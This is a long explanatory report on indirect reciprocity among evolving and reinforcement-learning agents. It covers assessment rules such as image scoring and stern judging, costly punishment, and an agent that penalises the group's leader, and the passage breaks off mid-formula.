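# Reputation and penalties for success among learning agents

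## Reputation, punishment and what it means to penalise success

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because agents help those with a record of helping others. Biologists and economists developed the idea to explain why people help strangers, and computer scientists now study it in populations of software agents. Indirect reciprocity needs a public record of each agent's behaviour, usually a score.

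In a hypothetical group of five agents, A to E, the agents trade help over many rounds and can see everyone's scores. A helps whenever it can and now has the highest score. E helps everybody except A. When refusing A makes too little difference, E starts giving up some of its own earnings to reduce A's, and later it tells the others that A's help was worthless. A has not cheated anyone. If A slipped to second place, E would help it again and target the new leader.

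E's conduct is a penalty for success, which is any act that makes an agent worse off because it is ahead, whether or not it got ahead by defecting (refusing help it could have given). A group full of agents like E might end up with nobody willing to be generous, or it might stop defectors from getting far ahead. Which happens depends on exactly what E penalises, what E gives up to do so, and how the act affects E's own reputation.

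### The donation game and its assessment rules

The standard model, the donation game, reduces trade to a donor's decision whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping leaves the donor at −1 and the recipient at 3, while refusing leaves both at 0. If two agents each decide as donor to the other, mutual help gives each of them 2, mutual refusal gives each 0, and one-sided help gives the helper −1 and the refuser 3. Refusing saves an agent 1 whatever its partner does, so the two-sided version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting but both do worse when both defect than when both help.

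An agent that never meets the same partner twice has no selfish reason to help unless word gets around. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes a reputation as a score that members of a group update when they see someone interact or hear gossip about it. The rule by which observers turn an observed action into a reputation is the social norm, or assessment rule. (Usage varies. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, keep "social norm" for the assessment rule together with the action rule, by which a donor decides whom to help.)

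The simplest assessment rule is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998. An agent's score goes up by one when it helps and down by one when it refuses, whoever the recipient was. An agent that turns away a known defector therefore damages its own score, an effect that *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes by calling a bad image contagious. Robert Sugden's standing rule avoids this effect because everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing a recipient in good standing.

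Stern judging also lowers the reputation of agents who help the undeserving. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 agents, each tribe with its own assessment rule. Agents could copy the strategies of neighbours with higher payoffs, and when a tribe lost a conflict, its rule shifted towards the winner's. The runs repeatedly converged on stern judging, even though the simulation allowed far more complicated rules.

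The table shows the donor's new reputation under each rule as either good or bad, following *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024). It uses the simple variant of the standing rule, which ignores the donor's previous reputation.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
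|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

The table does not include payoff. If A has a good name, E loses its own by refusing A under all three rules. If A got ahead by defecting and has a bad name, E loses its good name by refusing A under image scoring but gains one under the other two rules. Observers who follow these rules don't consider whether E acted because A was ahead, so an envious agent can appear principled as long as the leaders it refuses have bad reputations. The rules also differ in how much cooperation they can sustain. Image scoring generally cannot sustain rates above 50%, according to earlier results that *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* reviews, and stern judging does best among rules of this type.

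### Refusing, paying and downrating

An agent gives up the least when it sets a leader back by refusing to help. If E refuses to help A, E keeps 1 and A misses out on 3, so the gap between them is 4 smaller than if E had helped. But E can refuse only when it happens to be the donor and A the recipient, and it can't take away what the others give A.

Costly punishment can narrow the gap between two agents' payoffs. An agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's, and Kim and Murase write the punisher's loss as α and the target's as β. With α = 1 and β = 3, one punishment brings a punisher who is behind two units closer to its target and leaves both of them poorer. Researchers set these values very differently. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), an agent gives up 1 to hand out a ticket that takes 50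 from the receiver. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), an agent that punishes a cooperator loses 10 and the target loses 3. An agent that wanted only to catch up would punish repeatedly in the first setting, because each ticket gains it 49 on the receiver, but would not punish cooperators in the second, because it would fall 7 further behind each time.

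Costly punishment of a cooperator is usually called antisocial punishment; Dasgupta and Musolesi call it unjust punishment. Punishing defectors has a different weakness, because everyone benefits but only the punisher gives up payoff. This leaves room for second-order free riders, agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others. With α = 1, such an agent ends up 1 richer than an equally helpful neighbour that punished, so E would count it as a target.

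Kim and Murase worked out which assessment rules can sustain a fully cooperative population in which no agent gains by changing how it acts. Some of these rules give an agent a bad reputation for punishing a recipient in good repute. Others, surprisingly, give it a good one, but they are stable only if the cost of punishing, α, is greater than the cost of helping, c, because a donor that earns the same reputation either way will choose whichever costs it less. This condition protects A against agents that count only their own payoff, but it gives less protection against E, which also values A's loss in itself.

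The remaining method is to lower A's rating directly with a false report. In the models described so far, E loses nothing by doing this, and the harm to A comes later, from how other agents treat it. Under the simplest rules, where each new act overwrites the old reputation, Kim and Murase find that a good reputation is worth exactly b more than a bad one. One false report therefore lowers A's payoff by about 3, the same as one refusal, or by b + β if the group punishes agents with bad reputations. Under standing and stern judging, the false report also makes later refusals count as good behaviour, because every agent that refuses A while its reputation is bad, including E, earns a good reputation.

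Designers of rating systems for AI agents already plan for dishonest raters. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) models feedback between agents as a repeated game in which agents may report honestly, collude, or manipulate their ratings for strategic gain. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), language models compete in pairs and their peers score the answers. The two competitors can't judge, which removes the most obvious motive for a low score. But the judges have reputations in the same pool, so each may still prefer to see a high-ranked rival lose.

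Evidence from deployed systems mostly shows scores being inflated rather than successful agents being penalised. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined public scores for AI agents registered under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard, and looked for feedback from clusters of fake accounts. On Ethereum, 81% of the valid agents that offered a service had received such feedback, and the manipulators were mainly raising scores. Inflating one agent's score lowers the relative rank of its rivals, but this is different from marking a rival down because it leads.

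### Payoff, reputation and contribution

"Ahead" can mean that an agent has the highest payoff, the best reputation, or the largest contribution to others. In the opening scene, A had all three at once, which is not typical.

A player can earn a high payoff without contributing. Milinski gives the example of a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Each of four players may put €1 into a common pot, and the organiser doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four. If three players pay in and one does not, the three gain €0.50 each and the one who gave nothing gains €1.50.

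A good reputation need not come from contributing either. Under stern judging, an agent can immediately gain a good reputation by refusing to help one bad recipient, without giving or gaining anything else. Pacheco and colleagues consider it one of the rule's strengths that any agent can regain the best reputation in a single move.

A large contribution may earn an agent neither a high payoff nor a good reputation. If an agent meets five recipients with bad reputations in a row and helps them all, it gives them 15 units of benefit and ends with a payoff of −5. Under stern judging, observers also rate it bad.

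Whether penalties for success help or harm depends largely on these differences. In the public goods game, an agent that always punishes the richest player will mostly punish defectors, so to an observer it looks like an ordinary enforcer of cooperation. An agent that punishes the largest contributor is penalising the behaviour the group depends on. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that people in earlier experiments sometimes did this too, and did it more when they were competing to be chosen as partners.

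Antisocial punishment and penalties for success therefore overlap but differ. Fining the holdout with €1.50 because it is rich penalises success, but it isn't antisocial punishment, since the holdout defected. Antisocial punishment can also have nothing to do with success, as when an agent fines a struggling cooperator out of revenge. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter has to hold the target's action fixed and vary only how far ahead the target is. Many studies record the target's action but not how far ahead it was, so their counts of antisocial punishment are at best indirect evidence about E.

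### What a learning agent can know of a norm

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, used a basic form of it, Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every situation s (say, "the partner has a good reputation") and action a (say, "help"). The number estimates the reward to come. After an encounter that paid r and led to a new situation s′, the agent adjusts it:

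Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the step size, γ is a discount on future reward, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. With η = 0.01, as in their experiments, if an agent's table holds only zeros and it loses 1 by helping, its entry for helping falls to −0.01. The agent takes the action with the highest entry nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks at random to keep exploring.

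No entry in that table represents the norm. An agent knows stern judging only through the rewards it has received. If E refuses A, E gets 0 where helping would have brought −1, and a donor may later refuse E. Whether E's table ever reflects the link between the two refusals depends on how consistently the other agents act on reputations, and they are learning too. Early on they behave more or less at random, so refusing seems to carry no penalty. By the time their behaviour settles, E's own refusals have helped shape it. This is a real obstacle, and Anastassacos and colleagues found that such learners mostly ended up defecting even when stern judging was imposed from outside. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) avoids the problem of other agents changing by studying what a single learner can work out against a fixed population.

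Most of the theory of indirect reciprocity comes from evolutionary models, in which agents copy the strategies of others with higher payoffs. In a small population of such imitators, an agent can benefit on balance from penalising the leader, A, because fewer others copy A's strategy when A's payoff falls. A Q-learner, by contrast, gains nothing from A's loss itself, so it will learn to penalise a leader only if its own reward depends on its rank or if the leader's loss benefits it in some other way. Partner selection, in which agents choose whom they interact with, usually by reputation, can provide such a benefit, because more agents may choose E once A's score has fallen.

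### The nearest existing studies

A non-exhaustive search of preprints found no study in which learning agents gain or lose reputation for penalising a rival's success. This section therefore draws on studies that each cover part of the question.

The closest work is by Dasgupta and Musolesi, whose agents choose partners by reputation, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and then decide whether to punish. Cooperating adds 1 to an agent's reputation and defecting subtracts 1, while punishing a defector adds 2 and punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. The penaliser's reputation therefore changes according to the target's last action. Punishers see only those last actions, not payoffs or scores, so E could not have singled out A. When Dasgupta and Musolesi let punishers see reputations as well, cooperation fell. They take this to mean that punishment works better as a response to an agent's latest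 action than to its history. A habit of punishing high scorers could produce the same decline, and the cooperation rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The reward of 2 for punishing defectors is also an assumption about society, and it may be too generous, because even justified punishment did not change the punisher's reputation in the human experiments Milinski reviews.

Other studies supply pieces of the problem:

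- *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021) puts reputation and antisocial punishment into one model and finds high cooperation when agents have both reputations and the means to punish. Its agents evolve and do not learn.
- In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learners rate their neighbours through an evaluation function that they also learn, with their own objectives in view. That leaves room for self-serving ratings, although the purpose of the method is to raise cooperation.
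- *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) considers that a high-status agent may lose far more reputation than others for a single violation. Standing makes the penalty heavier there, but it still takes a violation to trigger it.
- The learners in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) give more weight to their neighbours' average payoff as the reputation of the neighbourhood rises, which is nearly the reverse of E's attitude to A.

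## Image scoring and the agent that refuses to help the leader

Refusing help is the least burdensome penalty E can impose on A, but under most assessment rules E loses some reputation by refusing. How much that loss matters depends on how many of the others learn of it. The original image scoring model can be used to calculate this.

### The 1998 model

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 100 players with image scores from −5 to +5 that everyone could see. A player's strategy was a single number k, and the player helped any recipient whose score was at least k. A player with k = −5 helped everybody, and one with k = +6 helped nobody. All scores started at 0 in each generation, so Nowak and Sigmund called a strategy cooperative if its k was 0 or less, meaning the player would help someone with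 no history.

In each generation the computer drew 125 donor–recipient pairs at random, an average of 2.5 interactions per player. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited k but not the image score. The same two players hardly ever met twice, so returned favours could not explain the helping.

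The population started with a random mix of strategies, and by generation 166 every agent used k = 0. This is the most demanding of the cooperative strategies because it refuses to help anyone whose score is below zero.

In simulations with 300 pairs per generation, Nowak and Sigmund added mutation by giving one offspring in a thousand a random strategy, and the population never settled. Discriminating players did well for a while. Then players who helped everyone spread among them by chance, since the two types earn the same when there are no defectors. Defectors invaded by exploiting the indiscriminate helpers, and strict discriminators eventually displaced the defectors. Cooperation lasted much longer in runs without unconditional cooperators. According to the companion paper in the same report, cooperation is also sturdier when defectors try to invade more often, presumably because long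 periods without invasions give the indiscriminate helpers time to spread.

E could not exist in this simulation because its rule needs a maximum score for receiving help, and the threshold k sets only a minimum. A player that helps someone with a score of 2 will also help someone with a score of 5. Random pairing would also have made refusing to help one particular player nearly pointless. With 100 players and 125 pairs per generation, E would be A's donor about once in 79 generations. Refusal could have had much effect only if many players refused whoever was near the top.

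A wide score range would also let E refuse some leaders without losing help. If everyone else uses k = 0, a player that has helped three times can refuse three leaders and still have a score of 0, which is enough to get help from everybody.

### How much the others need to know

Nowak and Sigmund then dropped the assumption that everyone sees every interaction. In a second set of simulations, about ten random onlookers observed each interaction and updated their own view of the donor. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Each player had the same number of interactions at every group size, but the ten onlookers were a smaller fraction of the larger groups.

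Their mathematical model simplifies this to two scores, good for a player that helped on its last turn as donor and bad for one that refused. Defectors never help. Discriminators help unless they know that the recipient is bad, and they know any given recipient's score with probability q. Discriminators can resist defectors only if

q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators can hold out against defectors only if agents know the other's score more than a third of the time. They also need enough rounds, because a bad score does no harm to a defector that never meets anyone again. The average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where q is the probability of knowing the other's score. That is about 2.4 rounds for q = 0.8 and 11 for q = 0.4. In the paper's own example, where help was worth ten times its cost and everyone knew every score, an average of 1.2 rounds was enough.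 Defectors still win if there are too few discriminators to begin with.

The condition has held up reasonably well. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* reports results consistent with it from a somewhat different model. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for reinforcement learners, γq > c/b, where γ is the learner's discount on future reward. These learners always refuse bad recipients and only have to learn whether to help good ones. Whether learners would learn to refuse bad recipients on their own is a harder question, which comes up later in this report with agents that must learn what a reputation means.

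### What a high payoff reveals

E can often see who is rich more easily than who has been helpful. Whether being rich is evidence of defection depends on the same threshold. The derivation below uses only the payoffs of the donation game and is not taken from the literature.

Suppose every agent gives once and receives once per round, and all of them help except for one rare defector. Potential donors recognise the defector with probability q and refuse it. The defector gets b whenever they fail to recognise it and never pays c, so it earns (1 − q)b per round. Everyone else earns b − c. The defector is richer if

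(1 − q)b > b − c, which simplifies to q < c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a defector earns 2.4 when q = 0.2 and 0.6 when q = 0.8, while the others earn 2 in both cases. The payoff table for indirect reciprocity in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* contains the same two quantities, since a defector there gets the full temptation payoff with probability 1 − q and the mutual-defection payoff, here zero, with probability q.

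So an agent that refuses to help the richest agent penalizes defectors when reputation is failing and cooperators when it is working, because the leaders in a group with good information are those who have been helping. This makes E harder to defend as a backup enforcer.

In a group with poor information, E can remove a defector's advantage but can't make defection a losing strategy. At q = 0.2, suppose a fraction s of donors refuse whoever is richest, whether or not they recognise a defector. The defector's income falls to 2.4(1 − s), which equals the others' 2 when s is one sixth. Once the defector is level with everyone else, donors can no longer identify it by its payoff. Pushing its payoff below the cooperators' requires information about what it did.

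This relies on quite strong assumptions, one of which is that defectors are rare. If they are common, they can earn more than cooperators even when q is above c/b, because cooperators give more of their help to defectors they fail to recognise. With q = 0.4, and with cooperators who keep their good reputation when they refuse a defector, the two types earn the same when a quarter of the population defects, and defectors earn more above that share.

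Another assumption is that all agents get equal numbers of turns. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, the computer drew donors and recipients at random, so the numbers could differ. A helpful agent that receives twice and gives once ends with 5, while an equally helpful one that receives once and gives twice ends with 1. Refusing to help the richer one penalises it for being lucky. An E that acts after two or three rounds is mostly reacting to noise. Even at q = 0.8, where a defector should fall well behind, it takes roughly 25 turns in each role before a cooperator's expected lead over the defector is twice the standard deviation of the difference between their payoffs. That estimate treats each agent's numbers of turns as independent Poisson counts.

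An agent may also be ahead because it hasn't paid for the system that tracks reputations. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) model this case in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*. An agent that helps exactly as the payers do but skips the fee ends up richer by the amount of the fee. In the basic model these evaders displace the payers however small the fee is, and cooperation collapses along with the reputation system. Sasaki and colleagues propose labelling anyone who hasn't paid "nasty" and refusing them help. With b = 1.5, c = 1, a fee of 0.3 and a 1% chance that intended help fails, about 61.5% of the possible starting mixes then lead to a population of payers.

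If helpers differ only in whether they evade helping, an agent that refused the richest would refuse the same evaders that the label identifies, so a penalty for success would support cooperation here. The label still works better because it continues to apply after an evader loses its lead.

### Refusing the leader under three rules

E's loss from a refusal is easiest to work out when a reputation depends only on the agent's last act as donor. An agent with a bad reputation keeps it until it next gives help or otherwise earns a good one, and during that time it is a recipient once on average. It loses b if the donor it meets knows its reputation, which happens with probability q, so the expected loss from a bad reputation is about qb. When everyone is informed, the loss is b, which agrees with what Kim and Murase found and with the formula for the long-term value of a good reputation in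 Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*.

Under image scoring, E saves c by refusing to help A and loses about qb. At q = 0.8, E saves 1 and loses 2.4. E loses the same amount by refusing a notorious cheat, so image scoring deters agents from refusing cheats as strongly as it deters envious agents from refusing generous leaders.

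Stern judging charges E only if A is in good standing. E again saves 1 and loses about 2.4 by refusing a good leader, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will help. At q = 0.2 it saves 1 and loses 0.6, and it will refuse. E doesn't care only about its own payoff, however. Suppose E values each unit that A loses as much as λ units of its own. Refusing then appeals to E if c + λb > qb, or

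λ > q − c/b.

With q = 0.8, E refuses only if it values A's losses at least a little under half as much as its own gains. Even with perfect information, this threshold rises only to two thirds. Reputation can therefore keep a mildly envious agent from refusing, but it gives a leader little protection against an agent that minds the leader's gains about as much as it values its own. This calculation assumes that E's turns as donor come up at random. An agent that expected to be a recipient several times before giving again would have more to lose by refusing.

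Now suppose the group adopts a third rule that treats anyone who is ahead as bad. If the rule otherwise works like stern judging, E saves c and earns a good reputation by refusing A, while helping A would give E a bad one. Any self-interested agent will then refuse the leader, even without envy.

Each refusal gives up a surplus of b − c. If one recipient in five counts as a leader at any given time, average earnings per round fall from 2 to 1.6, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response.

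Agents would probably change their behaviour, in ways that depend on what counts as leading. If leading means having a high score for helping, the obvious way to avoid being refused help is to stop helping before one's score gets too high. If it means having a high payoff, an agent near the top can avoid refusal by giving away some of its earnings, which benefits other agents.

Nowak and Sigmund tested something like the first case. Their players used strategies that helped only if the recipient's score was at least k and the player's own score was below a limit h. When all scores were public, the most common strategy had k = 0 and h = 1, so players stopped helping once their own scores were above zero. Players cooperated in 55% of interactions. When only some players saw each act, the most common limit rose to h = 4, because a higher score helped protect players against being unknown. A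 high score did not harm players in either version, but they still stopped helping once a higher score was useless. They would have a stronger reason to stop if a high score led others to refuse to help them.

A group can also prevent anyone from getting ahead without refusing to help leaders. Glynatsi and colleagues identify what they call equalizer norms, which give any agent that deviates from the group's behaviour the same fixed payoff. In one example (worked out here with b = 3, c = 1 and perfect information), observers consider every helper good and consider a refuser good two times out of three. If the rest of the group helps only good recipients, an agent that always helps receives 3 and loses 1, while one that never helps receives 3 two thirds of the time. Both earn 2 on average, so nobody can get ahead by defecting. But no one has a reason to help either, so the norm does not keep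 cooperation stable.

### Why image scoring fails

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that discriminators damage their own scores by refusing low scorers. By the values above, a donor who refuses a bad recipient saves c but loses qb. The donor therefore does better to help everyone if qb is larger than c, and to refuse everyone if qb is smaller. Helping the good while refusing the bad is never the best choice, except when qb equals c and all choices have the same payoff.

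This does no damage in a population of discriminators and unconditional helpers that never make mistakes, because no one is bad, so nobody refuses anyone and the two types earn equally. Mistakes create bad recipients, and discriminators then do worse for refusing them. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein, along with Panchanathan and Boyd, with showing that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once such errors occur. In 2001, Leimar and Hammerstein also questioned whether looking at the recipient's score was in a player's interest, and attributed much of the success in the original simulations to random drift.

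Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors* (2003) compares image scoring with standing. When their model included errors, image scoring could not sustain indirect reciprocity, but standing kept it evolutionarily stable. They point out that observers need more information to use standing, because they have to judge the intent behind a refusal as well as the act.

How far errors drag image scoring down can be calculated with the method Glynatsi and colleagues use to follow reputations. Let h be the share of agents with a good reputation, let donors help only good recipients, and let observers record the wrong reputation with a small probability μ. Under image scoring, a donor comes out good if it met a good recipient and observers recorded its help correctly, or if it met a bad one and they recorded its refusal wrongly. In the long run

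h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ,

and the only solution is h = 1/2, however small μ is. Half of all agents end up bad and half of all requests for help fail, which matches the 50% ceiling usually given for image scoring. Under stern judging the refusals of bad recipients count as good, and h stays at 1 − μ.

Image scoring can sustain cooperation in some other settings. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* mentions work by Brandt and Sigmund in which discriminators and unconditional cooperators coexist stably, provided that information spreads over time. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let agents choose which group member to help, if any. Cooperation was almost maximal with partner choice, whereas random pairing had produced the familiar cycles. A donor that can choose its partner can avoid a defector by helping someone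 else, so it doesn't have to lose reputation by refusing.

Partner choice also lets E avoid helping A without lowering its own image score. If E always picks someone else, it helps every time, and its score keeps rising. To notice anything wrong, an observer would need to look at E's whole history of choices and know how often a fair donor would have picked A.

### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for better rules in work published in 2004 and 2006. They let the donor's new reputation depend on the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's previous reputation. Eight combinations of assessment rule and action rule, known as the leading eight, were both fully cooperative and stable against any rare alternative strategy.

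Glynatsi and colleagues summarise what the eight have in common. A good donor helps good recipients and stays good by doing so. Any donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. The norms differ only in how they treat some encounters with bad recipients. The donor's new reputation after those encounters is as follows.

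| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad |

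Simple standing and stern judging are the only two that ignore the donor's own past, as Sasaki and colleagues note.

All eight therefore protect A only while it has a good reputation. They differ in how an E with a bad reputation can recover. Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, E can become good again by refusing to help a bad A, without giving up any payoff. Under the other four, it has to help someone. A group worried about envious agents would have some reason to prefer the other four, because they make a leader with a bad reputation a less attractive target.

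The labels in these norms can't show that A is the leader, which is what E dislikes about it. With only two labels, the most generous agent in the group and one that helped a single good recipient yesterday are both labelled good. To single out a leader, E would need a third label or some way to see payoffs, and the proofs of stability don't cover strategies that use such information.

Glynatsi and colleagues extended the analysis to error rates of any size, to rules that assign reputations with some probability and to costly punishment. In their framework, if observers using stern judging are wrong with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ, so helping is still worthwhile if (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds as long as observers are wrong less than a third of the time. The condition assumes that all observers make the same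 mistakes.

### When agents disagree about who is good

In the results on the leading eight so far, reputations are public, so all agents have the same opinion of any given agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes indirect reciprocity as building on a group's collective memories. Many groups lack such a shared memory, because each agent sees different events and sometimes misreads them. In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues found that most of the leading eight stop being stable when assessment is private and noisy. Theirs is the earliest study of these conditions that *The Reciprocity Gradient* lists.

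Under stern judging, a single mistake can lead to further disagreements about who is good. Suppose B misreads A's help as a refusal, so B considers A bad while everyone else considers A good. When D helps A, the others approve, but B thinks D has helped a bad agent and now considers D bad too. When B later refuses to help A, B believes it has done the right thing, but the others see it refuse a good agent and consider B bad.

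A rough calculation shows how fast this can spread. Let h now be the share of good opinions, and assume that any two agents' opinions of a third are independent. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor if the donor's action fits the observer's opinion of the recipient, which happens with probability h² + (1 − h)². If 10% of opinions are bad, 18% are bad after everyone has acted once, and then 30%, 42% and 49%. The share levels off at 50%, where a good reputation carries no information.

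Simple standing does better on the same assumptions. An observer disapproves only when a donor refuses someone the observer considers good, so the probability of a bad opinion is h(1 − h), and a 10% share of bad opinions becomes 9%. If observers also misjudge one act in a hundred, bad opinions settle at around 9%. Stern judging's severity towards those who help bad agents, which made it so successful in Pacheco and colleagues' simulations with shared reputations, makes disagreements multiply here. Real opinions are not independent, since agents often see the same events, so disagreements would spread more slowly. A high share of good opinions doesn't guarantee that a norm is safe from defectors.

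Private opinions also give E an excuse for refusing to help A, the leader, because any agent might sincerely believe that A is bad. E couldn't use this excuse against a good leader if reputations were public. Observers who think well of A will think less of E for refusing, but those who think badly of A will approve, and nobody can tell whether E acted from envy or an honest misunderstanding.

Making the leading eight norms more generous hasn't restored cooperation, whether agents sometimes help those with a bad reputation or observers sometimes overlook what would normally count as a bad act. If observers each forgive at random, they forgive different agents, which creates new disagreements. Forgiveness works better in direct reciprocity, where two agents respond to what they did to each other. There, forgiving occasionally stops one mistake from setting off a long run of retaliation.

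A public institution that announces one verdict for everybody prevents the disagreement. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* studies whether agents will go along with such an institution. Agents have to trust it, though, and an envious agent needs to mislead only that one assessor.

Finer scores have worked better. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* describes research led by Laura Schmid in which agents track reputations on a scale with more than two values. Schmid's team proved that under four social norms that use such scales, a population is more likely to recover from an initial disagreement, and recovers faster. Observers still consider an agent with a high score good after one bad report, so they continue to agree on how to treat it. However, the scale can be too fine, and an intermediate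 one works best.

The buffer protects A well against a single misreading or false report. It also protects E, which can refuse A now and then and still count as good as long as it helps the others often enough. A finer scale also shows E which of the good agents is leading, information that a two-valued scale hides.

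## Evolutionary models in which agents pay to punish

E can withhold only its own help from A by refusing, but if it pays to punish A, it can also take away some of what others have given A. Whether punishing benefits E overall depends on how observers rate punishers and on what the rest of the population does. Biologists have worked this out for simple games by finding which strategies survive when agents copy whoever earns more.

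### Punishment as a third choice for the donor

*Indirect Reciprocity Provides Only a Narrow Margin of Efficiency for Costly Punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) gives the donor in the donation game three choices: help, refuse, or pay α to make the recipient lose β. Every agent has a good or bad reputation, and observers update the donor's based on its action and the recipient's reputation. A norm labels each of the six combinations of action and recipient reputation as good or bad, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible norms. Donors follow one of nine action rules, each of which specifies one action towards good recipients and one towards bad recipients.

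With probability μ, observers give the donor the wrong reputation, and they all make the same mistake. Ohtsuki and colleagues measure how well the population can tell good from bad by q = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 when observers never err and 0 when reputations are random. (In the previous section, q was the probability of knowing an agent's score. The two quantities do much the same work in the formulas.)

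The search for stable strategies covered all 576 combinations of norm and action rule. Each combination was tested by assuming that the whole population used it and calculating the best action rule for a single agent in that population. A combination was stable if every other action rule would give that agent a lower payoff than the one the population used. The search also required that everyone would help everyone if observers made no mistakes.

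Two action rules passed. Under both, donors help good recipients, but they refuse bad ones under the first and punish them under the second. Refusing everybody is stable under all 64 norms but involves no cooperation.

The conditions for stability follow from the value of a good reputation. If donors refuse bad recipients, helping is worthwhile under the condition that the previous section gave for stern judging,

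qb > c.

If donors punish bad recipients, a bad reputation means losing b and suffering β as well, so a good one is worth b + β. Agents now have to be willing to pay for punishing as well as for helping, which requires

q(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α.

With b = 3, c = 1, α = 1 and β = 3, cooperation is stable under refusal if q is above one third, and under punishment if q is above one sixth. This means that observers can be wrong up to about 42% of the time under punishment before cooperation becomes unstable, compared with 33% under refusal.

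### Why punishment rarely pays

Even when everyone follows the action rule, a share μ of agents has a bad reputation by mistake. A donor that refuses one of them gives up a surplus of b − c. A donor that punishes one gives up the same surplus, and the pair then loses another α + β. Counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, average earnings per round are

(1 − μ)(b − c) with refusal, and

(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β) with punishment.

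The table applies these formulas to the values above. An agent in a population that refuses everybody earns 0.

| Observers' error rate | q | Help the good, refuse the bad | Help the good, punish the bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | stable, earns 1.9 | stable, earns 1.7 |
| 25% | 0.5 | stable, earns 1.5 | stable, earns 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | not stable | stable, earns −0.4 |

Refusing to help already disciplines defectors, and the donor keeps c instead of losing α. Whenever refusal is stable, it earns more than punishment. Punishment can be the best arrangement only if observers are too unreliable for refusal to work but reliable enough that punishing the innocent doesn't use up the gains from helping. In the paper's example, with b = 2, c = 1, α = 1/2 and β = 2, q must be between 3/7 and 1/2, which is an error rate between 25% and about 29%. If β rises to 2.5, this range disappears.

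The paper's conditions imply that punishment can be the best arrangement at some error rates only if α + β < b + c. A harsher punishment deters more but also does more damage each time observers make a mistake. With the values in the table, α + β and b + c are both 4, so punishment is not the best arrangement at any error rate. At an error rate of 40%, the population would be better off if nobody helped or punished anyone, yet no single agent gains by changing its behaviour.

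These results assume that everyone agrees on each agent's reputation. In simulations with private opinions, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that individual errors could destroy indirect reciprocity, but that enough gossip brought opinions back into agreement and restored the predicted outcomes.

### Punishing an agent in good standing

If punishing reduces a donor's payoff less than helping does (α < c), a stable norm has to give donors a bad reputation for punishing a good recipient. Otherwise they would all punish instead of helping. If punishing reduces the payoff more, the norm can give donors either a good or a bad reputation for it.

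How well this protects A depends on how much E minds A's payoff. As in the previous section, suppose E values each unit that A loses as much as λ units of its own. (The calculation is an extension of the model, whose agents care only about their own payoffs.) Compared with helping A, punishing it saves E the cost c, costs it α and leaves A worse off by b + β. If observers consider this bad, E punishes A when

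c − α + λ(b + β) > qV,

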